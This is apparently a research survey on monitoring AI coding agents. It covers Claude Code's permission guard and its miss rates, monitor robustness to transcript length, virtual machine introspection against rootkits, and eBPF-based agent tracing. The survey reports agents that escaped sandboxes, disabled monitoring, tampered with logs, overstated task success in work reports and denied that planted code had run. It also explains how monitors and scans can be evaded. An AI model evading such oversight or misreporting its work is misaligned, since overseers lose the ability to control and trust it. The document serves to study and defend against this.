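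The arguments for withholding the agent's rationale from a guard are that it may be mistaken and that it may persuade the guard. A guard that accepts a sincere but mistaken rationale repeats the agent's error. What an agent writes can also differ from what it does. In *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) found agents that wrote a proper refusal and still proposed the unsafe tool call. The refusal would mislead a guard that gave it any weight.

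A designer might let the agent's rationale raise the guard's suspicion but never lower it. That would stop the agent from using its rationale to persuade the guard to approve an action, but Claude's results on AgentDojo suggest it could also cause more false alarms, because the rationale made harmless actions look worse there.

A guard's verdict can also depend on where the action appears in the prompt. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that a model rates an action as less risky when it appears in the model's own earlier turn than when a user presents it. This is a risk for any design in which one model both acts and reviews its actions. The obvious precaution is to present the action to the reviewer in a fresh prompt, as material to assess.

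### What Claude Code's guard reads

The deployed guard in Claude Code's auto mode does not see the agent's rationale. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and Anthropic strips even the short description attached to a command, such as "Run test suite".

When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool outputs to the guard's transcript, the guard did worse on a set of cases in which agents had overstepped. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. The test added both kinds of text at once, so it doesn't show which one hurt the guard's performance. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* gives the general pattern some outside support, reporting that current monitors often do better with less information.

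A separate classifier scans the tool outputs that the guard doesn't receive and adds a warning to the agent's context if an output looks like an attempt to hijack the agent.

When an agent hands work to a second agent, or subagent, its instruction appears in the subagent's transcript where the user's message would normally be. A guard reading only that transcript would treat the first agent's requests as authorized by the user. Claude Code therefore runs the guard on the instruction when the first agent hands it over, while it is still identifiable as the agent's own. The guard reviews the subagent's actions again before the results go back to the first agent.

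Many actions never reach the guard, including reads, searches, and edits to files inside the project, which a developer can review later through version control. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, and edits to files outside the project do reach it, unless the user has set a narrow rule that allows them. Claude Code doesn't apply broader rules, such as one allowing any Python command, because they would let almost anything through unchecked.

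Anthropic also tested the guard on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The full two-stage guard missed 5.7% of them, while the first stage alone missed 1.8%.

Anthropic reported a 0.4% false positive rate and a 17% miss rate for real actions, but an independent test found much higher error rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used tasks that made the user's aim clear but not the exact target, the extent of the possible damage or the level of risk. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test covered 128 scenarios and 253 actions. The guard missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority (115 of 142) and blocked 20% of those that didn't (22 of 111).

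Those numbers and Anthropic's can both be correct, because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases, while Anthropic's false positive rate comes from ordinary traffic. Much of the gap also comes from file edits that the guard never received. Those edits still affect users who rely on auto mode, so 81% is a fair measure of the whole system on such tasks, but not of how well the guard judges what it reads.

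### Long records and summaries

In TraceSafe, guards' accuracy stayed roughly flat as traces grew to 22,000 characters, and guards did better on traces of 15 or more steps than on traces of five. Chen and colleagues suggest that tool definitions dominate a short trace, while a long one contains more of the agent's behavior. These results are compatible with the finding that frontier models did worse on long transcripts, because those models had 800,000 tokens to read first, whereas 22,000 characters is only a few thousand tokens.

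Xu lengthened sessions from 2 to 64 turns while keeping the information needed for the verdict in the transcript. The average score declined smoothly, but no individual monitor followed that pattern. Some continued to perform well, while two of the seven went from near-perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones. Their short-session scores did not predict this, so a designer has to test the particular model at the session length it will meet in use. Anthropic's guard blocked dangerous commands at the same rate regardless of session length, while the human testers in the same study stopped about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

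Summarizing a long record for the guard risks dropping a decisive detail. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the guard a compressed version alongside the full record. One model compresses the record into 16 vectors, lists of numbers in which it has learned to encode evidence of risk. A second model then reads the full record with those vectors attached as a guide to where the danger may be.

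Conversation length affected TRACE less than MAGE, a monitor that keeps a running text memory of safety-relevant events and updates it at each step. As conversations grew to more than 8,000 words, MAGE's safety rate, as defined by the benchmark, fell from about 78% to 55%, while TRACE's fell from 79% to 76%. The rate for a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way to detect unsafe records fell below 50%. This suggests that training a model on the task does not by itself make it robust to length, even when it doesn't rely on a summary that could leave out evidence.

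The compressed guide's contribution is harder to isolate. When Hong and colleagues removed it, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 93% to 48%. But they had frozen all of the second model except a final layer, so removing the guide also removed nearly everything they had trained.

Timing is also a problem for a guard. TRACE compresses a record after the run is over, when the last step can show which early steps mattered. A guard has to decide during the run, so it would have to compress the record again before every call or rely on a running memory such as MAGE's. Hong and colleagues leave a version for unfinished runs to future work. They also note that a person can't read the compressed vectors, which makes it harder to audit a decision that relied on them.

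## How did virtual machine introspection rebuild meaning from raw memory?

A guard that reads a shell command at least receives text that names a program. A monitor outside a virtual machine can read every byte of the machine's memory, but nothing in those bytes labels them as a process, a file or a network connection. Since the early 2000s, security researchers have developed several ways to recover these meanings.

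A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer. The operating system inside it is called the guest. The hypervisor is the layer of software beneath the guest, and it runs the guest and allocates the real processor, memory and devices. Virtual machine introspection (VMI) means examining a running virtual machine from outside.

### Why monitors moved outside the guest

An intrusion detector that runs on the computer it protects has direct access to files, processes and system calls. But an intruder who takes over the operating system can switch the detector off or feed it false information. *Stealthy Malware Detection Through VMM-Based "Out-of-the-Box" Semantic View Reconstruction* (Jiang, Wang and Xu, 2007) mentions a variant of the Agobot malware with code to find and remove more than 105 antivirus processes. A detector on the network is harder to attack, but it has to infer from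 the traffic what is happening inside the computer.

A hypervisor-level monitor can read everything in the guest, and software in the guest can't alter the monitor unless the hypervisor has a flaw. Hypervisors are also much smaller than operating systems. *SoK* (Jain, Baig and colleagues, 2014) counted 0.5 million lines of code in the Xen hypervisor and 12 million in the Linux kernel. Between 2006 and early 2014, people reported 24 vulnerabilities in Xen and 903 in Linux, though part of that difference may be because many more people were looking for flaws in Linux.

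A 2001 position paper by two computer scientists at the University of Michigan named the semantic gap. It proposed moving ordinary operating systems into virtual machines so that security services could run beneath them. Some services can work there without interpreting what the guest operating system is doing. A logger, for example, can record the inputs and timings needed to replay the guest's whole execution. But a service that checks whether someone has altered a file needs to know how the guest arranges files on its disk.

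Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003), in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, gave VMI its name and built a prototype called Livewire. They wanted the visibility of a detector on the host together with isolation from the host. Their design relied on three properties of a hypervisor:

- **Isolation:** software in the guest cannot tamper with the monitor.
- **Inspection:** the monitor can read the guest's memory, processor registers and device state.
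- **Interposition:** the hypervisor can step in when the guest attempts certain operations, such as writing to a protected area of memory.

Livewire used a modified version of VMware Workstation to expose the guest's state. A translation library interpreted that state to answer questions such as "Which processes are running?", and short Python programs applied the security policies. Most of the programs for periodic checks were under 50 lines long because the library handled the difficult work of interpreting the guest's state.

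Garfinkel and Rosenblum built the library from `crash`, an existing tool for examining Linux kernels. They noticed that reading a live guest from outside is nearly the same job as reading a kernel's memory with a crash analysis tool. `crash` got the layout of the kernel's data from debugging information the compiler had saved with the kernel.

In tests with publicly available attack tools, Livewire blocked all the kernel backdoors by making the kernel's code and other sensitive areas read-only. Another check searched all of memory for text typical of known malware. It often found malicious programs before they had run, sometimes while the guest was still downloading them. But the word "adore", the name of one such program, caused false alarms. It had worked as a search term in tools that scan selected files, but it was too general for a full memory search.

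Isolation also let the hypervisor suspend the guest if the monitor failed, and keep it suspended until the monitor restarted. When a detector installed on the computer it protects crashes, the computer usually keeps running unprotected.

### Listing processes from memory bytes

The standard example of bridging the semantic gap is listing a guest's processes. A user inside the guest can run `ps`, but a monitor outside it has to find the kernel's process list in memory and decode it.

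Linux records each process in a `task_struct` structure and links these records in a loop. Jiang and colleagues describe how their system, VMwatcher, reads the loop from outside a 32-bit guest. It needs the address of the first record, the layout of a record, and a rule for converting the guest's addresses into positions in physical memory. The address comes from `System.map`, a file that lists where the kernel keeps its named variables. The layout comes from the definition of `task_struct` in the kernel's source code. To convert a kernel address, VMwatcher subtracts `0xC0000000`, the start of the kernel's part of the address space, which corresponds to the first byte of physical memory.

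Suppose `System.map` puts the first record at `0xC0300000`. Suppose also that the link to the next record is `0x80` bytes into each record, the process ID `0xA0` bytes in, and the name `0x180` bytes in. (These numbers are made up, and the `0x` prefix marks hexadecimal.) The monitor then reads:

| Position in physical memory | Bytes | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| `0x003000A0` | `00 00 00 00` | Process ID 0, the kernel's idle process |
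| `0x00300080` | `80 40 E1 C7` | A link to address `0xC7E14080` |
| `0x07E140A0` | `01 00 00 00` | Process ID 1 |
| `0x07E14180` | `69 6E 69 74` | The name "init" |

The link's bytes appear in reverse because x86 processors store the lowest byte first. In Linux, each link points to the link field of the next record, not to the record's start. The monitor therefore subtracts `0x80` from the link to find the start of the second record, `0xC7E14000`. It then subtracts `0xC0000000` to find the record's position in physical memory, `0x07E14000`. It reads the ID and name there and follows the next link, repeating this until a link leads back to the first record.

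The bytes `01 00 00 00` could be a counter or a setting. They mean "process 1" only because the layout puts the process ID at that position. If a kernel update adds a four-byte field near the start of the record, a monitor with the old layout will read the wrong bytes and may report nonsense without an error.

Reading a program's own memory requires another translation, because each process has its own page tables mapping its addresses to physical memory. VMwatcher finds these tables through the process's record. It uses the first 10 bits of a 32-bit address to choose an entry in a directory of tables, and the next 10 to choose an entry in the table it points to. That second entry identifies a page of 4,096 bytes, and the last 12 bits give the position within the page. The lookup fails if the page is not in memory, for example because the guest has moved it to disk. Because of this, Livewire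 checked running programs for tampering one page at a time and skipped any missing pages.

Introspection takes much less work when the starting addresses are known. With the Linux address file, VMwatcher analyzed a guest's memory within half a second, regardless of memory size. For Windows, Jiang and colleagues assumed they had no such file, so VMwatcher had to search all of memory for byte patterns typical of the structures it needed. That took 10 seconds for 128 megabytes and 80 seconds for a gigabyte.

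The method also assumes that the guest's data is consistent when the monitor reads it. If the kernel is partway through adding a process to the list, it may have updated one link but not the other, and the monitor can report a fault that doesn't exist. Many tools avoid this by pausing the guest or working from a snapshot. A harder problem is that an intruder can take a process off the list while it keeps running.

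### Where the knowledge of the layout comes from

A process record is one of many structures in a kernel. Jain and colleagues cite a count of 29,488 core data structures, of 231 types, in a typical running Linux kernel. Their layouts could change with a different compiler or with any new version of Linux, which came out every two or three months. Much of the research after Livewire was on ways to find these layouts without having an expert work them out again for each version.

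| Approach | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written signatures | An expert on the particular kernel version | Someone has to update them when the kernel changes |
| Source code analysis | The kernel's source code | The code does not always show what a pointer leads to |
| Learning from execution traces | A trusted copy of the guest, and sample programs to run in it | Code that never ran is missing from the result |
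| Code placed in the guest | Permission to change the guest, and protection for the added code | The guest still has to run the code and report accurately |
| Trusted tools over the guest's memory | A clean copy of the guest's operating system | Inspection is slow |

**Hand-written signatures** are descriptions of data structures that an expert works out from documentation, source code or the compiled program. *A Survey on Hypervisor-Based Monitoring* (Bauman, Ayoade and Lin, 2015) found that 33 of 64 systems published between 2003 and 2014 relied on this kind of manual work. The work is tedious but not technically difficult, which is probably why it was popular with researchers who needed to support only one or two kernels.

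**Source code analysis** automates part of this work. The KOP system starts from the kernel's global variables and follows every pointer to build a map of the data in memory. It has to work out what each pointer can lead to, because C allows generic pointers that don't declare their target's type.

A pointer can have the correct type and still be invalid. When Linux is about to discard a directory entry, the entry may still point to memory that the kernel has already reused. This is harmless to the kernel, which never follows that pointer again, but a monitor that follows every pointer will misread whatever is there now. A later system, MAS, added checks to reject such pointers.

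**Learning from execution traces** draws knowledge from the operating system's own code. A programmer who doesn't know how Windows stores its process list can still easily write a program that gets the list from Windows. *Virtuoso* (Dolan-Gavitt, Leek and colleagues, 2011) turned such programs into monitors that run outside the guest.

The developer runs the small program in a training copy of the guest, inside an emulator that logs every instruction. The log includes the kernel's work on the request and a lot of unrelated activity. Virtuoso removes some of this unrelated activity, such as hardware interrupts, then works backwards from the program's output to find the instructions that contributed to it. For the Windows process list, this reduced the log from 302,082 operations to 75,141. Virtuoso translates the remaining operations into a program that reads kernel data from the watched guest's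 memory. Any writes go to a private copy, so the guest does not change.

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues generated 17 programs for Windows XP, Linux and Haiku, an operating system whose internals none of them knew. All of the programs worked except the one that read the time on Haiku. Haiku calculates the time from a counter in the processor, but the researchers tested the program on a saved image of memory, which did not include the counter's value. When they supplied it, the program gave the right time.

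A trace also misses any code that did not run during training. Windows, for instance, creates a stored copy of a process's name only when a program first asks for it. Traces from soon after startup included the code that creates this copy, but later ones often included only the code that reads it. Monitors built from the later traces could fail on a system where the copy did not exist yet. Combining more traces raised the success rate, but in a further test, a monitor built from the earliest trace alone worked on all 24 memory images.

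**Code placed in the guest** avoids the gap because the monitor can get the information it needs from the guest's own functions. Process implanting runs the monitor inside a randomly chosen process so that an intruder can't predict where it is. In Lares, hooks in the guest report events to a separate virtual machine, and the hypervisor protects the hooks from tampering. Bauman and colleagues counted 12 systems of this general kind. These systems give up some of the isolation that monitors gained by moving out of the guest, since even tamper-proof code may depend on the guest's kernel for its information.

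**Running trusted tools over the guest's memory** removes the need for training. *Space Traveling across VM* (Fu and Lin, 2012) describes VMST, which runs ordinary tools such as `ps` in a second virtual machine with a clean copy of the guest's operating system. When the clean kernel reads its process data for `ps`, VMST redirects the read to the same address in the guest's memory. `ps` then lists the guest's processes using trusted code from the second machine.

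VMST can't redirect every read, because the clean kernel would crash if it took its hardware state or the return addresses on its stack from another machine. VMST therefore redirects reads only during the relevant system calls, and it tracks which addresses derive from the stack so that it can exclude them. As in Virtuoso, writes go to a private copy.

Fu and Lin tested VMST with 20 Linux kernels, and 14 worked without changes. The other six, which were older, needed 53 extra lines of code because they used the stack to find the current process, and VMST does not redirect data derived from the stack. VMST therefore still required some knowledge of the operating system's internals, though much less than a hand-written monitor does.

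By 2014, Jain and colleagues considered the engineering problem, which they called the weak semantic gap, largely solved. They did not think the same of the strong gap, where the guest may mislead its observer. The engineering problem still takes work, though. Fellicious, Reiser and Granitzer note in *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) that hand-made rules need constant updates and that Volatility 3, a popular analysis tool, relies on a file describing the kernel's layout.

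Fellicious and colleagues instead trained machine learning models to recognize structures in raw memory. All their methods scored above 80% on F1, a measure that combines the share of structures found with the share of findings that are correct. Extra information about the memory, such as the headers that mark allocated blocks, improved the results. The researchers suggest using the methods to show an investigator where to look first. Errors at this rate are tolerable for that purpose, but would be a serious problem for a monitor that acted automatically on each finding.

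### Comparing the inside view with the outside view

Once a monitor can list processes from outside, it can compare its list with the guest's own. Livewire did this with a check called the lie detector, which ran commands such as `ps` inside the guest over a remote connection and compared the answers with the state Livewire read from outside. The check was especially effective against rootkits, malicious programs that hide an intruder's presence. All the rootkits in the test could hide processes, and the check worked whether they had altered the `ps` program or the kernel.

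Jiang and colleagues extended the comparison to files and to commercial antivirus software. In one experiment on a Windows guest, a rootkit called FU hid an SSH client, a program for connecting to other computers. The client was missing from the Windows Task Manager but appeared in VMwatcher's list.

In another experiment, a Windows guest held the files of two rootkits, but only one of them, Hacker Defender, was running. When Symantec's antivirus software ran inside the guest, it found only the inactive rootkit, because Hacker Defender was hiding its own files. The same software found both when it ran outside the guest, on the files that VMwatcher had reconstructed. The difference between the two scans also suggested which rootkit was active. The researchers tried more than 20 Windows and Linux rootkits, and VMwatcher detected them all.

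A mismatch can come from timing rather than from something hiding. When Fu and Lin compared the output of 15 tools run inside a guest with VMST's output for a snapshot, 8 differed slightly. The list from inside the guest had one extra process, `ps` itself, which was running when it made the list but had exited before the snapshot. Other differences were in the reported times. An alarm at every mismatch would report these too, so a monitor needs to take both views at nearly the same moment or allow for expected changes. Garfinkel and Rosenblum had also worried about this, but timing caused no false alarms in their tests.

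A detector could still miss malware in the guest's reconstructed files. Jiang and colleagues ran two Windows malware detectors on the files of a compromised Linux guest. Symantec's detector reported 21 infected files, although the researchers believed it had misidentified two of them as part of a worm. Microsoft's Windows Defender reported none, apparently because it looked only for Windows malware.

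### What introspection costs

Jain and colleagues report slowdowns of 9.3 to 500 times for VMST. These figures describe the inspecting program, not the guest. Fu and Lin found that VMST's redirection made ordinary tools 9.3 times slower on average, and `ps` about 20 times slower. The figure of 500 comes from two small kernel modules that Fu and Lin wrote, for which VMST had to intercept every instruction. One of them still listed all the guest's processes in 0.06 seconds.

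A slow inspector uses processor time even if it doesn't slow the guest. Jain and colleagues point out that this may not matter on a desktop with idle cores, whereas a cloud company could have rented those cores to another customer. A later system, HybridBridge, combined the approaches of Virtuoso and VMST and was about ten times faster than VMST, according to Bauman and colleagues.

Virtuoso's programs took 0.45 seconds to list processes for Windows but 6.4 seconds for Linux, where listing them requires opening and reading a set of special files, which involves much more code. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues considered their prototype too slow for continuous monitoring but fast enough for examining saved images of memory.

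Moving a monitor outside the guest can also save time. All seven antivirus products that Jiang and colleagues timed finished faster outside than inside, probably because the host had more memory and faster disk access.

A monitor can reduce its overhead by scanning less often, but it can then miss anything that starts and finishes between two scans. Jain and colleagues describe a system whose scans took 50 milliseconds each. Scanning once every 5 seconds kept the overhead to about 1% (0.05 ÷ 5). If a malicious process starts at a random time and runs for half a second, the chance that it overlaps with one of these scans is about (0.5 + 0.05) ÷ 5, or 11%. Scanning every half second would ensure an overlap but raise the overhead to about 10%.

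Scanning also detects a change only after it has happened. To prevent a change, the hypervisor has to intercept the write, and all the prevention systems that Jain and colleagues surveyed used some form of memory protection to do this. Memory protection can add very little overhead if the protected data should never change. Livewire's protection of kernel code, for example, had no measurable overhead in normal use because nothing triggered it.

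Protecting data that changes constantly is much harder. The hypervisor would have to intercept every write, which Jain and colleagues say would add prohibitive overhead, and a single write may not be enough to judge by. Adding a process to a linked list takes several writes, and the list is briefly inconsistent between them. A monitor that checked after the first write would raise a false alarm each time the guest started a program.

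## Why is reconstruction not enough when the watched system may mislead?

Every technique for reading a guest from outside depends on the guest's kernel arranging its data in the layout the monitor is built to read, but a compromised kernel can change that layout.

### Two problems with one name

Jain and colleagues argued in 2014 that researchers were using "semantic gap" for two different problems. The weak semantic gap is the engineering problem of building tools that reconstruct processes and files from raw memory when the guest behaves as expected. The strong semantic gap is the security problem of doing the same when the guest may be trying to mislead those tools. They considered the strong gap still open, and complained that readers had to study a paper closely to tell which problem it addressed.

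Researchers had moved monitors out of the guest virtual machine because they didn't trust its operating system, but they then relied on that same operating system to interpret the guest's memory.

| Approach | What it takes for granted about the guest |
|---|---|
| Hand-written signatures | It runs the kernel version the expert studied and is not actively hostile |
| Automated learning, from source code or a trusted copy | It behaves in use as it did in training, and attacks leave changes that last until the next scan |
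| Code placed in the guest | It runs the added code and gives it accurate information |
| Trusted tools over the guest's memory | It behaves identically to the clean copy |

These tools assume that the guest starts out clean and that any intruder who later compromises it makes only limited efforts to confuse the monitor. Jain and colleagues describe several ways an intruder could exceed those limits.

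An intruder can change the code the kernel runs so that programs inside the guest get filtered answers. Usually, the hypervisor defends against this by making the code read-only, and an administrator approves each add-on module, which works only if the administrator can recognize a bad one. An intruder can also leave the code alone and change the data. Linux keeps one record of processes for listing and another for scheduling, and a process missing from the list can still be in the schedule. Monitors check for violations of rules, such as the rule that every scheduled process should also be listed, but this approach assumes that someone has worked out all the important rules in advance. A more thorough intruder could change the layout of the data after the monitor has learned it. Researchers had mostly set this possibility aside by assuming that other protections would keep the kernel's code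 intact.

Some assumptions are hard to test. *Introspections on the Semantic Gap*, a 2015 magazine article on the same argument by Jain, Baig and colleagues, gives the example of the program name in a process record. A monitor can easily read the name, but verifying that the named program is the one running is difficult. The article adds that the tools are still useful, because operating systems can be benign in practice.

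One line of work reduced how much the monitor has to trust the guest. Researchers altered fields in a clean kernel's records and noted which ones crashed the kernel when changed. A monitor can then recognize records by those fields alone. An intruder who tampers with them crashes the system they are hiding in, although the monitor may still mistake other data for a record.

### When the monitor looks

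A synchronous monitor responds to events. For example, when the guest tries to write to a protected page of memory, the hypervisor pauses the guest until the check is finished. A periodic monitor reads memory at intervals while the guest keeps running.

To prevent an operation, a monitor must be synchronous, because its check has to finish before the operation does. The periodic systems that Jain and colleagues surveyed found rootkits only after infection, and usually responded crudely, by powering off the virtual machine and alerting an administrator.

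Synchronous checks are practical only for rare events, and even a narrow check can run too often. Kernels often store pointers to code, which should not change, on the same memory page as data that changes constantly, such as a file's size. The hypervisor protects whole pages, so every change of file size sets off a check. A system called HookSafe reduced the number of these checks by moving the pointers to their own read-only area.

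A hostile guest may be able to evade a monitor that scans only periodically. Scanning disturbs the timing of the guest's memory accesses, so an intruder might learn when scans happen and restore the data just beforehand. In 2015 Jain and colleagues knew of nobody who had done this successfully. Some evidence is also missing from any single scan. For instance, whether an outgoing packet belongs to an open connection may depend on a sequence of operations that has left no trace in memory by the time the monitor scans.

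### Evidence from an untrusted guest

Jain and colleagues thought that refining existing tools might never remove the need to trust the guest. They suggested, as one alternative, making the guest supply evidence that the hypervisor can check. They modeled this on InkTag, a system that lets a trusted application run safely on an untrusted operating system.

Suppose the application asks the operating system to map a file into memory, so that the application can read it like ordinary data. The application also reports this request to the hypervisor. When the operating system changes the application's page tables, it has to report which request the change serves. The hypervisor then checks that the change affects an appropriate region of the application's memory, that the processor state on return to the application is sensible, and that the contents match stored hashes (short fingerprints) of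 the file. These checks let the hypervisor verify the operating system's explanation without trusting the operating system.

The method depends on a trusted application to report what it requested. Introspection usually has no such application, so Jain and colleagues offered InkTag as a research direction, not a solution.

They also proposed searching for contradictions. In some distributed systems, a faulty participant can be detected because it signs contradictory messages to different partners. A monitor called Lycosid applied a similar test to a guest by comparing the page-table address in a processor register with the address in the supposed process record. A mismatch is strong evidence that something is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is, because an intruder could falsify both records consistently. The comparison is therefore most useful when falsifying one of the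 records would defeat the intruder's own purpose, as with a register that the processor needs to run the hidden process.

### When the hypervisor is untrusted too

Cloud providers now offer confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the provider's hypervisor can't read it. An intruder can still break into such a machine over the network, and a monitor in the hypervisor can no longer inspect the machine's memory for signs of the intrusion.

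In *00SEVen*, Schwarz and Rossow (2024) restored introspection on AMD processors by putting the monitor inside the virtual machine, at the highest of four hardware privilege levels, with the guest's operating system at a lower one. They assume, among other things, that the intruder and the cloud provider don't cooperate, since a provider could warn an intruder to clean up before an inspection.

*RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption for Arm's confidential virtual machines. Its monitor runs in the trusted firmware that manages these machines, outside both the guest and the hypervisor. The owner can request a scan, but the request passes through the hypervisor and reveals the timing to it. In a second mode, the firmware picks the times itself, so the hypervisor cannot predict whether a given entry into the guest will include a scan. The monitor finds the kernel's system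 call table by starting from a processor register and searching memory, so it doesn't depend on an address file that someone could have altered in transit.

Qu and colleagues tested RealmEye by hiding a process with Diamorphine, a public rootkit. `ps` inside the guest no longer listed the process, but RealmEye did, and it also flagged the two system-call entries the rootkit had replaced. On a clean kernel, the lists from inside and outside the guest matched exactly. The tests ran in a simulator because no commercial hardware with Arm's feature was available. The simulator doesn't model processor caches, so the timings indicate only relative overhead.

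RealmEye changes who can read the guest's memory, but it does much less to ensure that the memory is interpreted correctly. It follows the kernel's own list of processes and takes field positions from the guest's compiled kernel. This method works against Diamorphine because that rootkit leaves the list intact and instead filters what programs inside the guest receive. Qu and colleagues say that the results stay trustworthy even when a rootkit fully controls the kernel, but such a rootkit could change the list or the layout. They didn't test one that does, so on this evidence the strong semantic gap is still open.

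### What corresponds to what

Research on agents has adopted the vocabulary and some of the architecture. *AgentSight*, by Zheng and colleagues, uses "semantic gap" for the distance between an agent's intent and its actions. *Airlock*, by Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), treats an agent much as RealmEye treats a guest. It assumes that the agent can take over its machine's kernel and that the host beneath may collude with the agent. It therefore puts the supervisor, which checks and logs file and network requests, in a separate confidential virtual machine. As reasons to plan for a hostile agent, the paper cites agents that escaped their sandboxes during training at OpenAI, and audits that found agents disabling monitoring and tampering with logs.

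The correspondence below is partly inference, as the last column records.

| Part | Introspection | Agent monitoring | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched system | The guest operating system and its programs | The agent, its tools and the operating system they run on | Abdollahi and colleagues |
| Trusted observer | The hypervisor, or firmware beneath it | A supervisor that the agent can't alter | Abdollahi and colleagues |
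| Data to interpret | Kernel data structures | Tool calls, logs, rationales and final reports | Inference |
| Key to the data | Source code or a known memory layout | Tool definitions and documentation | Inference |
| Comparison of views | The guest's process list against its memory | The agent's trajectory against its system calls | Bühler and colleagues |

A guard also fits the comparison, as a synchronous monitor. Agents look easier to monitor this way than guests, though this is again an inference. A turn may include hundreds of tool calls, which is few enough for a designer to stop the agent at every consequential one, whereas a guest writes to memory far too often for anyone to check each write. Overhead becomes a problem again when a single tool call starts a program that makes thousands of system calls.

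### Lessons that carry over

The clearest lesson is to observe the agent from a place it does not control. As Bühler and colleagues put it, an agent's own record is evidence only as far as the agent cooperates. Independent observation can also miss attacks. In their tests of malicious add-ons, agents carried out the planted attack in 18 runs, and AgentSpy missed 4 of them. In all four, the attack had only changed a setting inside the project that would do harm later if the agent used it.

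An agent's account can be wrong even when the agent isn't hostile. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Among the claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% of those that could be classified overstated the task's success. It was often reasonable in introspection to assume a benign guest, but it isn't reasonable to assume that an agent's report is accurate, even when nobody is attacking the agent.

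Agents sometimes misreport the very fact an investigator would need. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes trials in which agents could end up running planted code. Agents mentioned the security problem in thirteen final reports, and in three of those they denied that the code had run. Independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions in those three trials.

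Comparing views can catch such errors, but the views have to be made comparable first. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) translates an agent's plan, its final report and its log of tool calls into six types of action before comparing them. Yang and colleagues instead gave a language model both the report and the preceding record, with instructions based on the errors they had catalogued. The model scored 93% on macro-F1, an average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports. That was about 13 points higher than when its instructions were a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

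That score applies to claims the records can settle. Of the 395 challenged claims, 56 remained unclassified because the records did not establish the state of the work.

Signed receipts are a close counterpart to checkable evidence. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a design in which the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call, with hashes of the input and output, the number of results and the time. The model never has the signing key, so if it cites a call that didn't happen, there will be no valid receipt. If it reports five messages from an email search that returned three, the report will conflict with the receipt. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) moves the signing outside the agent's process and records whether a failed call was rejected before it ran or failed while running. The difference matters because a call that failed partway may already have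 changed something.

A receipt is evidence of what a tool returned, which may differ from what the tool did. In the SolarWinds attack, which Kim and colleagues analyze, intruders altered a software update before the company signed it, so the signature was valid. About 18,000 organizations installed the update.

Receipts also lack a precise request to check results against, which InkTag's hypervisor got from a trusted application. For an agent, the nearest equivalent to that application is the user, but a request like "tidy up the old branches" doesn't specify a result that a program can check in the same way. This limit is an inference from the two designs.

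Designers should also write down what the monitor trusts and what still holds if that trust is misplaced. Abdollahi and colleagues do this for Airlock. If the agent takes over its own virtual machine, the file and network policy still applies. If an intruder takes over the supervisor's machine, enforcement and the protection of passwords and keys both fail, but earlier log entries remain intact. For a guard, designers might write that it relies on the harness to pass on the exact call that will run.

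### Where the comparison fails

A guest's kernel has a definite state, so a good enough monitor can find out whether a process is running. But whether an agent's action carries out the user's request is often a matter of judgement. Zheng and colleagues contrast ordinary software, whose intent programmers encode in source code, with an agent, whose intent is in natural language that a model interprets as the agent runs.

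Systems designed for hostile agents do not claim to solve this problem. Airlock's guarantees do not cover the intent behind actions its policy permits. *AgenticOS* (2026) requires agents to declare what they will do, but aims only to make it hard for them to turn an undeclared purpose into external effects.

A conventional hypervisor can read all of a guest's memory, but someone monitoring an agent usually can't inspect the bank or cloud service that the agent calls. Airlock explicitly excludes misuse of authorized remote services. This suggests that better interpretation of local data can't close this part of the gap, and that the monitor would need evidence from the service itself.

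Tools also change faster than kernels, and Jain and colleagues found that hand-written monitors couldn't keep up even with kernel releases. The operator of a remote tool can change it between two calls, and an agent can write a new program during a task. A monitor based on the old behavior may receive no signal that the behavior has changed.

There is also no clean copy of an agent to compare with, as there was of a kernel. Bühler and colleagues scored how similar an agent's repeated runs of a task were, where 1 means the same commands, files and network hosts in the same proportions. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated runs of one task averaged 0.60, while sets that mixed in runs of a very different task averaged 0.30. The score is usually enough to distinguish the two kinds of set, but a difference between a trusted run and a suspect run may just be the agent's normal variation.

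## Can a monitor below the agent link system events to a request?

Comparing an agent's log with the machine's own record can expose a contradiction, but an investigator often also needs to know which request led to a particular file change or connection. Several recent research systems, all built on eBPF, try to make that link from inside the operating system kernel, where they don't need the agent's cooperation.

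### What eBPF provides

An eBPF program is a small piece of code that an administrator loads into a running Linux kernel. Loading it requires no change to the kernel's source code and no kernel module (*ClawLess*, 2026). The program attaches to a hook, such as the point where the kernel starts a new process, and runs each time execution reaches it. The kernel's verifier checks the code before the program loads. According to Cui and colleagues, the verifier must establish, among other things, that the program will finish and use only valid memory, or it rejects the program.

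Some hooks are in the kernel and cover processes, files and connections. Others, called uprobes, attach to functions in ordinary programs and libraries. An eBPF program can store data between events in tables called maps and pass records through a buffer to a program outside the kernel for slower analysis.

Unlike a hypervisor, an eBPF monitor runs inside the kernel it observes, so it has to trust that kernel. Cui and colleagues assume that the agent has not gained kernel privileges.

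### How AgentSight joins two streams

AgentSight collects the agent's conversation with its model and the agent's effects on the machine, then joins them. The conversation is encrypted on the network, so Zheng and colleagues attach uprobes to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, the library functions that encrypt outgoing text and decrypt incoming text. This lets AgentSight read the prompts and responses as plain text. The uprobes don't remove any encryption that the model's provider has added, so Codex's reasoning would still arrive as a short summary and an unreadable block.

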